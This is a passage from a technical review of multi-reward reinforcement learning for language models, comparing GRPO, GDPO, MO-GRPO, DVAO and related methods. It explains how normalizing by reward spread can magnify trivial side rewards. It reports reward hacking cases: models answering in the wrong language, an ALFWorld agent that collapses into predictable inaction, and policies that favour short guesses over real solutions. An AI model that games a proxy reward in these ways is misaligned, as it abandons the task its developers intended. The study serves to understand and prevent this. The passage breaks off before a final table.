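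The best evidence that scale caused the reward hacking is an experiment in which Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and used those fixed values to normalize the rewards throughout training. The reward hacking disappeared, and the results were only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. The rewards therefore needed comparable scales, but the scales didn't have to be recomputed for each group. Fixed values fit poorly if the data vary, however. For example, Llama's average readability score was 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social-media posts.

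Larger groups made the imbalance worse. As the group grew from two responses to six, Sarashina's readability under GRPO rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its BLEURT score fell from 0.67 to 0.64, while MO-GRPO's scores hardly changed. But a reward with widely spread scores doesn't always lower the other one. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model gained readability under GRPO with no loss in BLEURT.

Unlike Dr. GRPO, GRPO divides every advantage in a group by the group's standard deviation. Dividing them all by the same number can't change a correlation, so the theorem implies the same pressures for both methods. But Llama's readability rose to only 0.77 with Dr. GRPO, compared with 0.90 with GRPO. GRPO probably moved it further in the same direction because its updates are larger. These rewards have standard deviations well below 1, so dividing by them enlarges the advantages.

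In English-to-Chinese translation of social-media posts, the readability score had about eleven times the standard deviation of BLEURT. Before training, Llama answered in something other than Chinese 14.7% of the time. GRPO raised this to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. To fix the reward, the researchers added a large penalty for output that wasn't Chinese. Under GRPO, the rate then dropped to 1.2% and the win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, almost as much improvement as changing the scaling would have given. MO-GRPO reached a win rate of 74.0% with the same penalty.

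Equal pressure from two rewards can also leave a model roughly where it started. In an instruction-following test, one reward was a learned preference score that tends to favour long answers, and the other favoured answers near a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying near the starting model as the right outcome when two important rewards conflict. A developer who cared more about the preference score would disagree and would have to add weights, which the experiments didn't include.

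### How different rewards end up with the same advantage

Liu and colleagues normalize each reward separately to address a different problem, the information GRPO loses when it combines several rewards into one total. In their example of two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO gives the better response the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. Their method, GDPO, gives it twice the advantage for earning both.

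In this example, GRPO loses only the size of the difference, since the better response still gets the positive advantage. With more responses, it can also fail to distinguish between responses that earned different rewards. Suppose that of four responses, A earns only the correctness reward, B and C earn only the format reward, and D earns nothing. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives A, B and C the same advantage of +0.58. Per-reward normalization gives A +0.73 and B and C +0.42 each, because only one response was correct while two were well formatted, and the rarer success has a higher z-score.

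Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to continuous scores in *BalCapRL*. They trained models to caption images, with rewards for precision, coverage of the important details and good writing. They prove that, with the other responses held fixed, GRPO gives a caption the same advantage for any combination of scores with the same total. A precise but clumsy caption can therefore receive the same advantage as a fluent but inaccurate one.

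Per-reward normalization changes which captions tie but doesn't eliminate ties. Within a group, it still adds the scores after dividing each by its reward's standard deviation. If precision has a standard deviation of 0.1 and writing quality 0.2, a caption's advantage stays the same when it gains 0.1 in precision and loses 0.2 in writing quality. Whether this is a better tie than the one in the raw sum depends on how much the designers care about each reward.

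GDPO then normalizes the sums across the batch. Otherwise, using more rewards would make the updates larger, because the sum of K z-scores has a standard deviation of √K if the rewards are uncorrelated and K if they are perfectly correlated.

Normalizing within each group instead would undo the method's main benefit, because in a group of two, earning both rewards would again bring the same advantage as earning one. Dividing the whole batch by the same number keeps the two-to-one ratio between them. Without the batch step, some of Liu and colleagues' training runs failed to converge.

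### Tool calls in the wrong format

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model answers a request by choosing an external function and filling in its parameters. The format reward was 1 if the response had all the required parts in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, depending on how well the function names, parameter names and values matched the reference. They trained Qwen2.5 models on about 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four responses per question, and averaged the results of five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

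| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without dividing by the SD | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better on both measures at both sizes, but plain GRPO also learned the format fairly well, even though the correctness reward had six times the range. The mismatch in scale slowed learning from the format reward but didn't prevent it. GDPO also includes the batch step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of equal scales. A run that only divided the correctness reward by six would have helped to separate the two effects.

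The variant without division by the standard deviation ended with 0% correct format. Its correctness reward during training was about as high as GDPO's and higher than GRPO's, so the model was learning correctness but not the format. Liu and colleagues conclude that removing the division can make training unstable.

The two versions of GRPO balance the rewards identically within each group, so the difference in results must come from how much each group contributes. Suppose four responses in a group differ only in format, and one gets it right. That response's advantage is +1.73 if GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and +0.75 if it doesn't. In another group, all four responses get the same format score, but one scores 3 for correctness and the others score −3. The response that scores 3 has an advantage of +1.73 with division and +4.5 without. Removing the division therefore makes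 the advantage for correctness six times as large as the advantage for format, which probably explains why the model never learned the format.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the divisor matters. The variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts, and in the paper's example of three rewards, the variance of a single large-scale reward makes up 91% of that sum. CorrGRPO leaves the summed reward unchanged but replaces the covariances in the divisor with correlations, so that no reward dominates the divisor. Within a group this changes only the size of the advantages, so the large-scale reward in the example keeps a pressure of about 0.98 and the other two stay at about 0.31 each. CorrGRPO still had the highest average pass rate on four coding benchmarks at all four model sizes. For the largest model, it reached 51.49%,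 compared with 47.28% for GRPO and 48.88% for GDPO. At the three smaller sizes, GRPO and GDPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

GDPO's advantage was less consistent in another comparison on tool calling. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with several sets of rewards, all on scales from 0 to 1. With two rewards, GRPO and GDPO reached almost the same training reward (0.986 and 0.985) and accuracy on new prompts (0.479 and 0.474). With three, GDPO was ahead on both measures, although GRPO's accuracy varied widely between runs. With four, GDPO had a higher training reward (1.257 compared with 1.116), but both methods had an accuracy of about 0.52 on new prompts. Since the rewards already had similar ranges, normalization had less of a mismatch to correct.

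*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, lists four attempts at per-reward normalization based on GDPO. None beat a baseline that gave the secondary rewards only for correct answers. The collection attributes this to normalization diluting the correctness signal, but one run was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory, so the attempts are weak evidence against the method itself.

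### Equal scales and unequal difficulty

A reward's spread is a poor guide to how easily the policy can raise it. In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) proposed the same normalization as MO-GRPO after noticing that their format reward levelled off early in training while accuracy was still improving. The normalization raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points over GRPO when they trained a model to identify aircraft, flowers and cars. Liu and colleagues saw a related pattern in mathematics, where models trained with either GRPO or GDPO first learned to write short answers, at the expense of correctness.

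A prompt can also be so difficult that one reward has no effect on the update. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models that generate several tokens at once, with one reward for correct answers and another for speed. They normalized each reward separately because, in a raw sum, the coarse correctness reward outweighed small differences in speed. But when every response to a prompt was wrong, all the responses received the same correctness reward, and only speed affected the update, so they discarded prompts for which the model produced no correct response. If a model solves a problem once in 20 attempts, a group of eight responses contains no correct answer 66% of the time, and even a group of 32, the size they used, contains none 19% of the time. In those groups, only the other rewards affect the update, whether developers normalize before or after adding.

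## When does dividing by the spread magnify a trivial reward?

When every response in a group fails the main task, the update depends on whichever other rewards still differ between responses. Under GRPO, a small coefficient on those rewards doesn't keep the update small, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the coefficient.

### How the coefficient cancels

Suppose four answers to a mathematics problem are all wrong, and a brevity reward scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The developer multiplies brevity by a coefficient w before adding it to correctness, which is worth 1 point. Correctness is the same for all four answers, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The coefficient then appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

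A = w(s − s̄) / (wσₛ) = (s − s̄) / σₛ

Here s is an answer's brevity score, s̄ is the group's average and σₛ is the standard deviation. The advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 whether the brevity weight w is 0.1 or 0.01. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, the shortest answer's advantage would be 0.03 when w is 0.1 and 0.003 when w is 0.01. With the division, the advantages shrink only if w is small enough to make the spread comparable to the tiny constant that some implementations add to the divisor.

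The coefficient has an effect again if even one answer is correct. If the longest of the four were correct and w were 0.1, its advantage would be +1.73, and the three wrong answers would get between −0.63 and −0.53. Lowering w to 0.01 would shrink the gaps between the wrong answers about tenfold. The coefficient therefore works as intended only on prompts that get both correct and wrong answers. It cancels when every answer is wrong, which is common on hard problems, and when every answer is correct, which is common on easy ones.

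Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, describe the problem in groups where every answer is correct. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose between quick, short and long reasoning. In the quick and short modes, the reward for a correct answer falls slightly with every token. Under their settings, two correct short-mode answers of 500 and 510 tokens earn rewards that differ by about 0.0007, but in a group of two, dividing by the spread would give them advantages of +1 and −1. They removed the division because they expected it to divert training from harder problems to shortening answers the model already gets right. After training, the model used 41% fewer tokens on a mathematics benchmark than before, and its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the division.

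Magnifying the reward for brevity does less damage when every answer in a group is correct than when every answer is wrong. Length is a reasonable tie-breaker between correct answers, but rewarding brevity among wrong answers only trains the model to write shorter wrong answers.

### Rare passes and rare failures

The division also affects a pass-or-fail reward that does vary within the group. If a proportion p of the responses pass, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The z-score of a pass is therefore

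(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

and the z-score of a failure is −√(p/(1 − p)).

| Pass rate | Pass, z-score | Failure, z-score | Pass, mean subtracted only | Failure, mean subtracted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +4.36 | −0.23 | +0.95 | −0.05 |
| 50% | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 95% | +0.23 | −4.36 | +0.05 | −0.95 |

Values as large as 4.36 require a group of at least 20. In a group of eight, the limit is 2.65.

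Over many large groups, training on the z-scores in effect raises 2 arcsin(√p) instead of p, because the slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)). On this scale, raising p from 95% to 99% counts about three times as much as raising it from 50% to 54%, and exactly as much as raising it from 1% to 5%.

Extra weight on rare successes can be useful, since a lone correct answer to a hard problem is worth learning from. But normalizing each reward separately gives rare failures the same extra weight, so it also magnifies rewards that the model has almost mastered. Suppose that 10 of 20 responses are correct and 19 are well formatted, and that the one badly formatted response is correct. Its advantage is 1.00 − 4.36 = −3.36. A wrong, well-formatted response gets −1.00 + 0.23 = −0.77, so the update pushes the badly formatted correct answer down more than four times as hard as each wrong one. Adding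 the raw scores before normalizing would give both responses −0.90.

In this group, one format point offsets 2.3 correctness points. That ratio grows as format failures get rarer, until a group contains none and the format reward has no effect. Some methods counter this by weighting each reward by how much it can still improve, which a later section covers.

### The Dark Room experiments

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how far a small reward can divert a model from its task. The main experiments used ALFWorld, a text game where an agent does household tasks. Success earned 10 points and failure earned nothing. Each attempt could last up to 50 moves, and four attempts at the same task formed a group.

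At each move, the model also had to predict features of what it would observe next, such as its location and whether certain objects would be visible. A program checked the prediction and gave it an accuracy score Φ between 0 and 1. The extra reward for the move was 0.1 times the change in that score:

r = 0.1 × (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

Over an attempt, these rewards sum to 0.1 times the difference between the last score and the first, because the intermediate scores cancel. The total always lies between -0.1 and 0.1, so its size is at most a hundredth of the reward for success.

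That limit gave no protection, because the training software normalized individual moves instead of whole attempts. Four attempts of 50 moves each give 200 numbers, and a z-score among 200 numbers can reach about 14. When all four attempts fail, the moves differ only in their prediction rewards and in a 0.1-point penalty for invalid actions. Wang measured advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9 in these groups, compared with about 0.1 without dividing by the spread.

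The table gives success rates for a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, averaged over the last six checks during training.

| Training setup | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, coefficient 0.1 | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, coefficient 0.03 | 0.0% |
| Prediction reward, coefficient 0.01 | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the SD | 51.6% |
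| No prediction reward, no division by the SD | 52.6% |
| Prediction reward, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% |
| Random reward with matched variance | 23.4% |

Cutting the coefficient tenfold did not change the outcome. The largest advantages were about 7.2 at a coefficient of 0.1, 9.1 at 0.03 and 7.3 at 0.01. Before the runs finished, Wang had registered a prediction that they would behave alike.

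With a coefficient of 0.1, the model at first learned faster than the one without the prediction reward, and its success rate reached 34.4% at step 25. The rate began to fall around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. In replays, a smaller model that had collapsed in the same way visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. It also made fewer invalid moves than the healthy model, and its predictions had become perfect. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that tries to minimize surprise doesn't simply stay in a dark room.

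The collapse reinforces itself. As the agent keeps to predictable places, it succeeds less often, so more groups contain only failures and the prediction reward has more influence on training. In a run with groups of eight, the share of all-fail groups rose from roughly half to 100%, after which the task reward had no influence. Removing the division 70 steps after a collapse didn't reverse it, because there were no successes left to learn from.

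Training without the division from the start is the most informative test, because it changes only one setting. It prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still didn't help. In a final test on 140 games, the model with the prediction reward and no division succeeded 52.9% of the time, and the model with neither succeeded 57.9% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

The random reward varied as much as the prediction reward, but the model couldn't control it. Success still fell by 26 points, so magnified noise is harmful by itself. Success fell to zero only when the model could learn to exploit the reward, though not every exploitable reward had that effect.

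The problem can also occur without all-fail groups. Wang repeated the experiment in WebShop, a simulated online shop that gives partial credit for near matches, so scores within a group rarely tie. The prediction reward lowered success from 60.4% to 1.0%, and removing the division restored it to 59.4%. So the main reward doesn't have to be constant for this to happen, as long as it varies less than the side reward.

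Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch didn't cause a collapse in ALFWorld. That run ended at 48.4%, against 55.2% for its baseline without the prediction reward. It probably avoided collapse because a batch usually contains some successes, which keep the divisor large.

Wang also tried normalizing the prediction reward separately, as GDPO does, and capping its contribution at 0.1. The model didn't collapse, but two runs scored 27.9% and 32.1% in the final test, while matching runs without the prediction reward scored 42.9% and 40.7%. The size of the advantages can't explain the lower scores, because the capped advantages measured about 0.07, less than the 0.098 in the harmless run without division. Wang's explanation is that a separate z-score keeps the pressure constant however small the real differences in reward become, whereas the pressure shrinks with those differences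 when GRPO only subtracts the mean.

The experiments have several limits, most of which the paper states. They used one model family, one agent framework and one design of prediction reward, with a quarter of the usual training budget. Most of the setups were run only once, and the coefficient sweep was evaluated only with the 32-game checks made during training. The logs also don't separate the spread caused by predictions from the spread caused by the invalid-action penalty. This matters most at a coefficient of 0.01, where even a full-point change in prediction accuracy changes the reward by only a tenth of the penalty for one invalid action. Cancellation follows from the algebra only while the prediction rewards dominate the spread, which may not always have been true in that run. Wang still attributes the collapse to the prediction reward, because the baseline runs had the same penalty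 and never collapsed.

The four failed attempts at per-reward normalization in Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) are weaker evidence. Verma explains that the method is not GDPO, although it has the same initials. It normalized five rewards for a search agent: answer accuracy, grounding in the retrieved sources, cost, redundancy and an action penalty. Verma argues that these rewards are correlated, so their separate advantages partly cancel. This is plausible for cost, since agents that search well tend to search more. But accuracy and grounding rise together, so their z-scores should reinforce each other. The dilution described earlier is a simpler explanation, because with five uncorrelated rewards of equal weight the pressure on accuracy is only 0.45. The logs don't show whether the division magnified trivial differences, and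 the book describes no matched run that differed only in normalization.

### Small differences that are mostly noise

The prediction reward in ALFWorld was accurate. Many learned rewards are not, and the division then magnifies scoring errors. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each score as a true value f plus random noise with variance τ². The variance within a group is then approximately

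σ² ≈ Var(f) + τ²

GRPO scales the total variance of a group's rewards to 1, however much of it is noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. In a group whose true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, noise makes up 4% of the variance. In a group whose true values have a standard deviation of only 0.02, it makes up 96%. After the division, both groups have the same influence on the update. Without the division, the second group's squared advantages would add up to about 4% of the first group's.

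Removing the division limits how much a group of near-ties can contribute. It doesn't make the second group's scores more reliable, because it rescales signal and noise equally.

Li and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary chat prompts with a learned quality reward. Removing the division raised its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its win rate on creative-writing prompts from another benchmark from 61.1% to 68.1%. They also trained versions that multiplied the quality score by a measure of how much a response differed from the others in its group. When this measure was based on meaning, removing the division increased the number of distinct answers in a diversity test from 3.35 to 5.49 but hardly changed the creative-writing results. On mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made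 little difference.

This pattern fits the noise explanation but doesn't prove it, because removing the division also changes the overall size of the updates, which could account for part of the improvement.

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out the same problem in image generators. Its method subtracts the group mean, raises each difference to a power greater than one so that small differences count for even less, and divides by the batch standard deviation. On a test of whether images match their prompts, a 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.67 with this method and 0.54 with a version of GRPO. The method changes both the divisor and the shape of the advantages, so the gain can't be credited to either change alone. Another remedy, covered in the discussion of ranks, replaces the scores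 with pairwise win rates.

### The case for dividing

Wang cites Ge and colleagues (2026), who defend the division as an adaptive step size. Dividing by the spread enlarges the updates from groups with small reward differences. In their analysis, this helps training converge, provided the variance within a group reflects performance on the task.

For a policy whose only parameter is a logit that sets its pass rate p, the slope of the pass rate with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.0475 at 5%. If the update only subtracts the mean, the logit moves 5.3 times more slowly on the harder prompt. Dividing by the spread, √(p(1 − p)), reduces the gap to a factor of 2.3. For a single reliable reward, the division therefore helps the model learn from problems it rarely solves.

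The experimental evidence on removing the division is mixed. When Liu and colleagues removed it in their tool-calling experiments, the model never learned the required format. In ALFWorld without the prediction reward, the model did at least as well without the division, but only one run omitted it.

### When high variance means information

Per-reward normalization gives every reward the same spread. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, take the opposite approach and give more weight to rewards that vary more within the group, because they regard high variance as a sign of a strong learning signal. Their formula weights the z-score zₖ of each reward by its standard deviation σₖ as well as by a fixed weight wₖ:

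A = Σ wₖσₖzₖ / Σ wₖσₖ

Multiplying a z-score by its standard deviation gives the raw score minus its mean. The numerator is therefore the weighted sum of the raw rewards, centred on the group mean, so within each group DVAO splits optimization pressure among the rewards just as GRPO does on that sum. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, while DVAO divides by the weighted sum of the rewards' standard deviations, which is at least as large. The more the rewards conflict, the smaller DVAO's update is relative to GRPO's. With two rewards of equal weight and spread and a correlation of −0.8, DVAO's advantages are 0.32 times as large as GRPO's.

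DVAO avoids magnifying rewards the model has nearly mastered. In the group of 20 above, it gives the badly formatted correct answer −0.63, the same as the wrong answers. But the coefficient still cancels when every response is wrong. Correctness then has a standard deviation of zero and drops out of the formula, so the side reward gets all the weight and a full z-score.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and for staying within a length limit. The table shows accuracy, followed by the share of answers within the limit, both averaged over five benchmarks.

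| Method | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8%, 90.4% | 33.3%, 94.3% |
| Accuracy reward only | 39.9%, 77.8% | 52.6%, 63.5% |
| Raw sum, then normalize | 39.0%, 96.4% | 46.3%, 98.7% |
| Normalize, then add | 38.8%, 96.2% | 45.4%, 98.8% |
| GDPO | 13.4%, 97.8% | 14.7%, 100.0% |
| DVAO | 42.2%, 99.9% | 47.5%, 99.9% |

DVAO was the most accurate method that used both rewards, although the larger model did five points better when trained on accuracy alone. Since DVAO balances the rewards in each group exactly as the raw sum does, its lead over the raw sum must come from how much each group contributes. GDPO's poor results are harder to interpret. It differs from normalizing and adding only in its extra batch step, so the balance between rewards can't explain why it did so much worse.

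Whether high variance should get more weight depends on where it comes from. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained agents only on the prompts whose rewards varied most within a group, which usually improved results. When they split the prompts into four sets by variance and trained a separate model on each, performance fell steadily from the highest-variance set to the lowest.

They then increased how random the outcomes of moves were in FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice. Choosing high-variance prompts gave a clear advantage up to 50% randomness, but the advantage disappeared between 80% and 100%. At that point, rewards varied mostly because of luck, so high variance no longer identified prompts the model could learn from.

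Random noise can distort the weighting of rewards in the same way. In the bandit experiment by Ichihara and colleagues, the noisiest reward had the widest spread. DVAO would give that reward about 79% of the weight if the policy chose arms at random and the groups were large.

Scoring the same response several times can help tell noise from real differences. If those scores vary as much as scores across different responses, the variance is mostly noise. For an agent in a random environment, the equivalent check is to replay the same actions. Neither check would have flagged the prediction reward in ALFWorld, because it measured real differences in prediction accuracy. But those differences were a poor guide to whether the agent was completing its task.

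## Does putting rewards on equal scales protect a hard one from an easy one?

Normalizing a reward changes the spread of its scores but not how much the policy has to learn to raise them, which depends on the task and on what the policy can already do. For example, one reward might give 1 for a correct answer and another might give 1 for staying under 200 tokens. If half the responses in a group meet each criterion, the two rewards have the same range, standard deviation and z-scores. Yet the policy can meet the length limit just by stopping early, while correct answers may take hundreds of training steps to become more common.

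### A length limit that models learn within 100 steps

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately, on competition mathematics. One reward gave 1 point for a correct answer, and the other gave 1 point for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. They trained three models for 500 steps, with 16 responses per problem. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model earned nearly the maximum length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered under both methods, but more under GDPO. After about 400 steps, it started to fall again under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO.

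The table shows accuracy on AIME, the hardest of the five test sets, followed by the share of responses over the limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for every model, but all three models were still less accurate on AIME after training than before. On the easier test sets, accuracy mostly held steady or rose. The limit itself may have caused some of the loss on AIME, since the untrained models exceeded it on most of those problems.

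A developer who cares more about correctness would naturally lower the weight on the length reward. Liu and colleagues tried this with the seven-billion-parameter model, then tried gating, which means giving the length reward only when the answer is correct. The cells again show AIME accuracy and the share of responses over the limit.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
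| 1.0 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

Without the gate, weights of 0.75 and 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit. Only at 0.25 did the share clearly rise.

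A small calculation suggests why GDPO needed such a large cut in the length weight. Suppose 8 of 16 responses are correct, and one of the correct ones is the only response over the length limit. Its z-scores are +1 for correctness and −3.87 for length, because a rare failure gets a large z-score. A short wrong answer gets −1 and +0.26. With a length weight of 0.5, the long correct answer totals −0.94 and the short wrong one −0.87, so the wrong answer still scores higher. With a weight of 0.25, the totals are +0.03 and −0.94. The correct answer scores higher once the weight falls below about 0.48. Under GRPO, the length weight can also cancel, as explained earlier.

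At full weight, gating raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but it also raised the share of responses over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the accuracy gain is about 1.4 problems, and the average gain over all five test sets was 1.6 points. The experiment has no run trained on correctness alone, which would show how much the gated length reward still lowers accuracy.

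Liu and colleagues report that changing the weights had more predictable effects once the gate was in place. On AIME, this is clearer for GRPO, whose share of overlong responses rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight fell. Under GDPO, nearly all the increase came when the weight was first cut, from 1.0 to 0.75.

### Why the easy behaviour wins

Li and colleagues prove that an easy reward wins under a family of aggregation rules. They use the simple model from the opening section, except that some responses can earn both rewards. The policy chooses among three actions for one prompt. The easy action, such as a short guess, always earns the easy reward. The hard action, such as a worked solution, is an attempt at the hard reward. The third action earns nothing.

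The easy and hard actions have the same probability, η (eta), of earning both rewards. When the hard action doesn't earn both, it earns the hard reward with probability ρ (rho).

| Outcome | Easy action | Hard action |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | η | η |
| Easy reward only | 1 − η | 0 |
| Hard reward only | 0 | (1 − η)ρ |
| Neither reward | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

The theorem covers any rule f that gives the same score for earning only the easy reward as for earning only the hard one, and a lower score for earning neither. Earning both must score at least as high as earning only one. The plain sum of the two rewards meets these conditions, and so does their maximum.

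Under such a rule, the easy action always has the higher expected reward. Both actions earn the two rewards together equally often, so those cases cancel. In the remaining cases, the easy action always collects the payment for a single success, while the hard action collects it only with probability ρ. The difference is

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × [f(one reward) − f(neither)]

This difference is positive unless η or ρ equals 1. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the plain sum averages 1.10 points for the easy action and 1.01 for the hard one. The sum can therefore be higher for the easy action even when the policy earns the hard reward nine times out of ten.

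GRPO uses advantages instead of expected rewards, so the proof needs another step. If the other responses in a group stay the same, raising one response's reward never lowers its advantage. The easy action therefore has a higher average advantage than the hard one under any policy. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so once the policy no longer takes the action that earns nothing, the easy action's average advantage must be positive and the hard action's negative. Training then raises the easy action's probability until it is almost one, regardless of where the policy started.

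The hard action can still become more likely for a while. In one simulation with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the policy started with 45% of its probability on the hard action and 5% on the easy one. The hard action's share rose at first because it was better than doing nothing, but the easy action later reached 99%, after 10,235 updates. In a simulation with ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.8, which started with only 1% on the easy action, this took about a million updates. The theorem gives the end point of training but not how long a real run would take to reach it.

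The theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, which adds separate z-scores for each reward. MO-GRPO can give different advantages to a response that earns only the easy reward and one that earns only the hard reward, depending on how rare each success is in the group. This can favor the easy action. Suppose η is zero and a group contains one guess and seven worked solutions. Only the guess earns the easy reward, so its z-score for that reward is +2.65. No z-score in a group of eight can be lower than −2.65, so the guess's z-score for the hard reward can at most cancel this. The guess therefore gets a positive advantage unless all seven solutions are correct.

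Guessing has less of an advantage if worked solutions often earn the easy reward too. In simulations with groups of eight and ρ = 0.9, a policy that had settled on the hard action stayed there under MO-GRPO if η was above 0.18. At ρ = 0.8, η had to exceed 0.49, and at ρ = 0.75 or below, the policy drifted towards guessing for every η up to 0.6. Even above the thresholds, a policy that started with enough guesses ended up guessing. In this model, equal scales protect the hard reward only if the policy already earns it reliably and many responses satisfy both.

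### How small must the easy reward's weight be?

Unequal weights break the symmetry that the theorem relies on. Let the hard reward have weight w_h and the easy one w_e. The expected rewards are

- easy action: η(w_h + w_e) + (1 − η)w_e
- hard action: η(w_h + w_e) + (1 − η)ρw_h

The terms with both rewards cancel again, and so does the factor 1 − η. The hard action has the higher expected reward if

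ρw_h > w_e

If the hard action succeeds one time in five (ρ = 0.2), the hard reward needs more than five times the weight of the easy one. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 are enough, since 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 is more than 0.1, but weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are not, since 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 is less than 0.2.

This condition determines the outcome if the update only subtracts the group mean, as in Dr. GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the threshold. For groups of eight with η = 0, Li and colleagues calculated the largest ratio of easy weight to hard weight that still leads to the hard action. The GRPO columns differ in the starting policy, which puts either 85% of its probability on the hard action or 60% on the easy one.

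| ρ | Mean subtracted only | GRPO, mostly hard at the start | GRPO, mostly easy at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | none found | none found |

GRPO tolerates larger weights on the easy reward than the condition allows when ρ is high, but at ρ = 0.2, even giving the hard reward a thousand times the weight of the easy one did not preserve the hard action.

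The reason is the cancellation described in the previous section. Consider a group with one guess and seven worked solutions, where each solution has a 20% chance of success and the easy reward has a tiny weight. All seven solutions fail with probability 0.8⁷, or about 21%. The guess then has the only non-zero reward and gets an advantage of +2.65, however small that reward is. In the other 79% of groups, at least one solution succeeds and the guess's advantage is negative but usually mild, such as −0.38 when one solution succeeds and −0.58 when two do. The guess's average advantage over all groups is about +0.13, so training favours it.

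A dataset usually contains problems of varying difficulty, so a single pair of reward weights has to work for the hardest ones. Under GRPO, no pair works if the policy rarely solves those problems.

### What the model leaves out

The most important simplification is that the success rate, ρ, never changes. In real training, a model can get better at solving problems, which makes the hard action more rewarding. A fixed success rate cannot explain why GDPO recovered in the mathematics experiments after the length reward had reached its maximum. The outcome of a real run may depend on whether the model improves before it stops attempting solutions.

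The model's easy and hard actions also have the same fixed η. No action gets better at earning both rewards at once, whereas a real policy might learn to write solutions that are both short and correct. Each prompt has its own table of probabilities, so guessing on a hard problem can't spread to easier ones, as it might in a network with shared parameters. The calculations use average updates with no KL penalty, and the theorem covers two yes-or-no rewards.

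### Short guesses and negative answers

Li and colleagues then trained real models on hard mathematics problems, with a limit of 512 tokens per response. In one setting, the easy reward went to responses under 200 tokens. In the other, it went to any response whose final answer was a negative number, although only about 5% of the problems had negative answers. The table shows how often a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved a problem within four attempts (pass@4).

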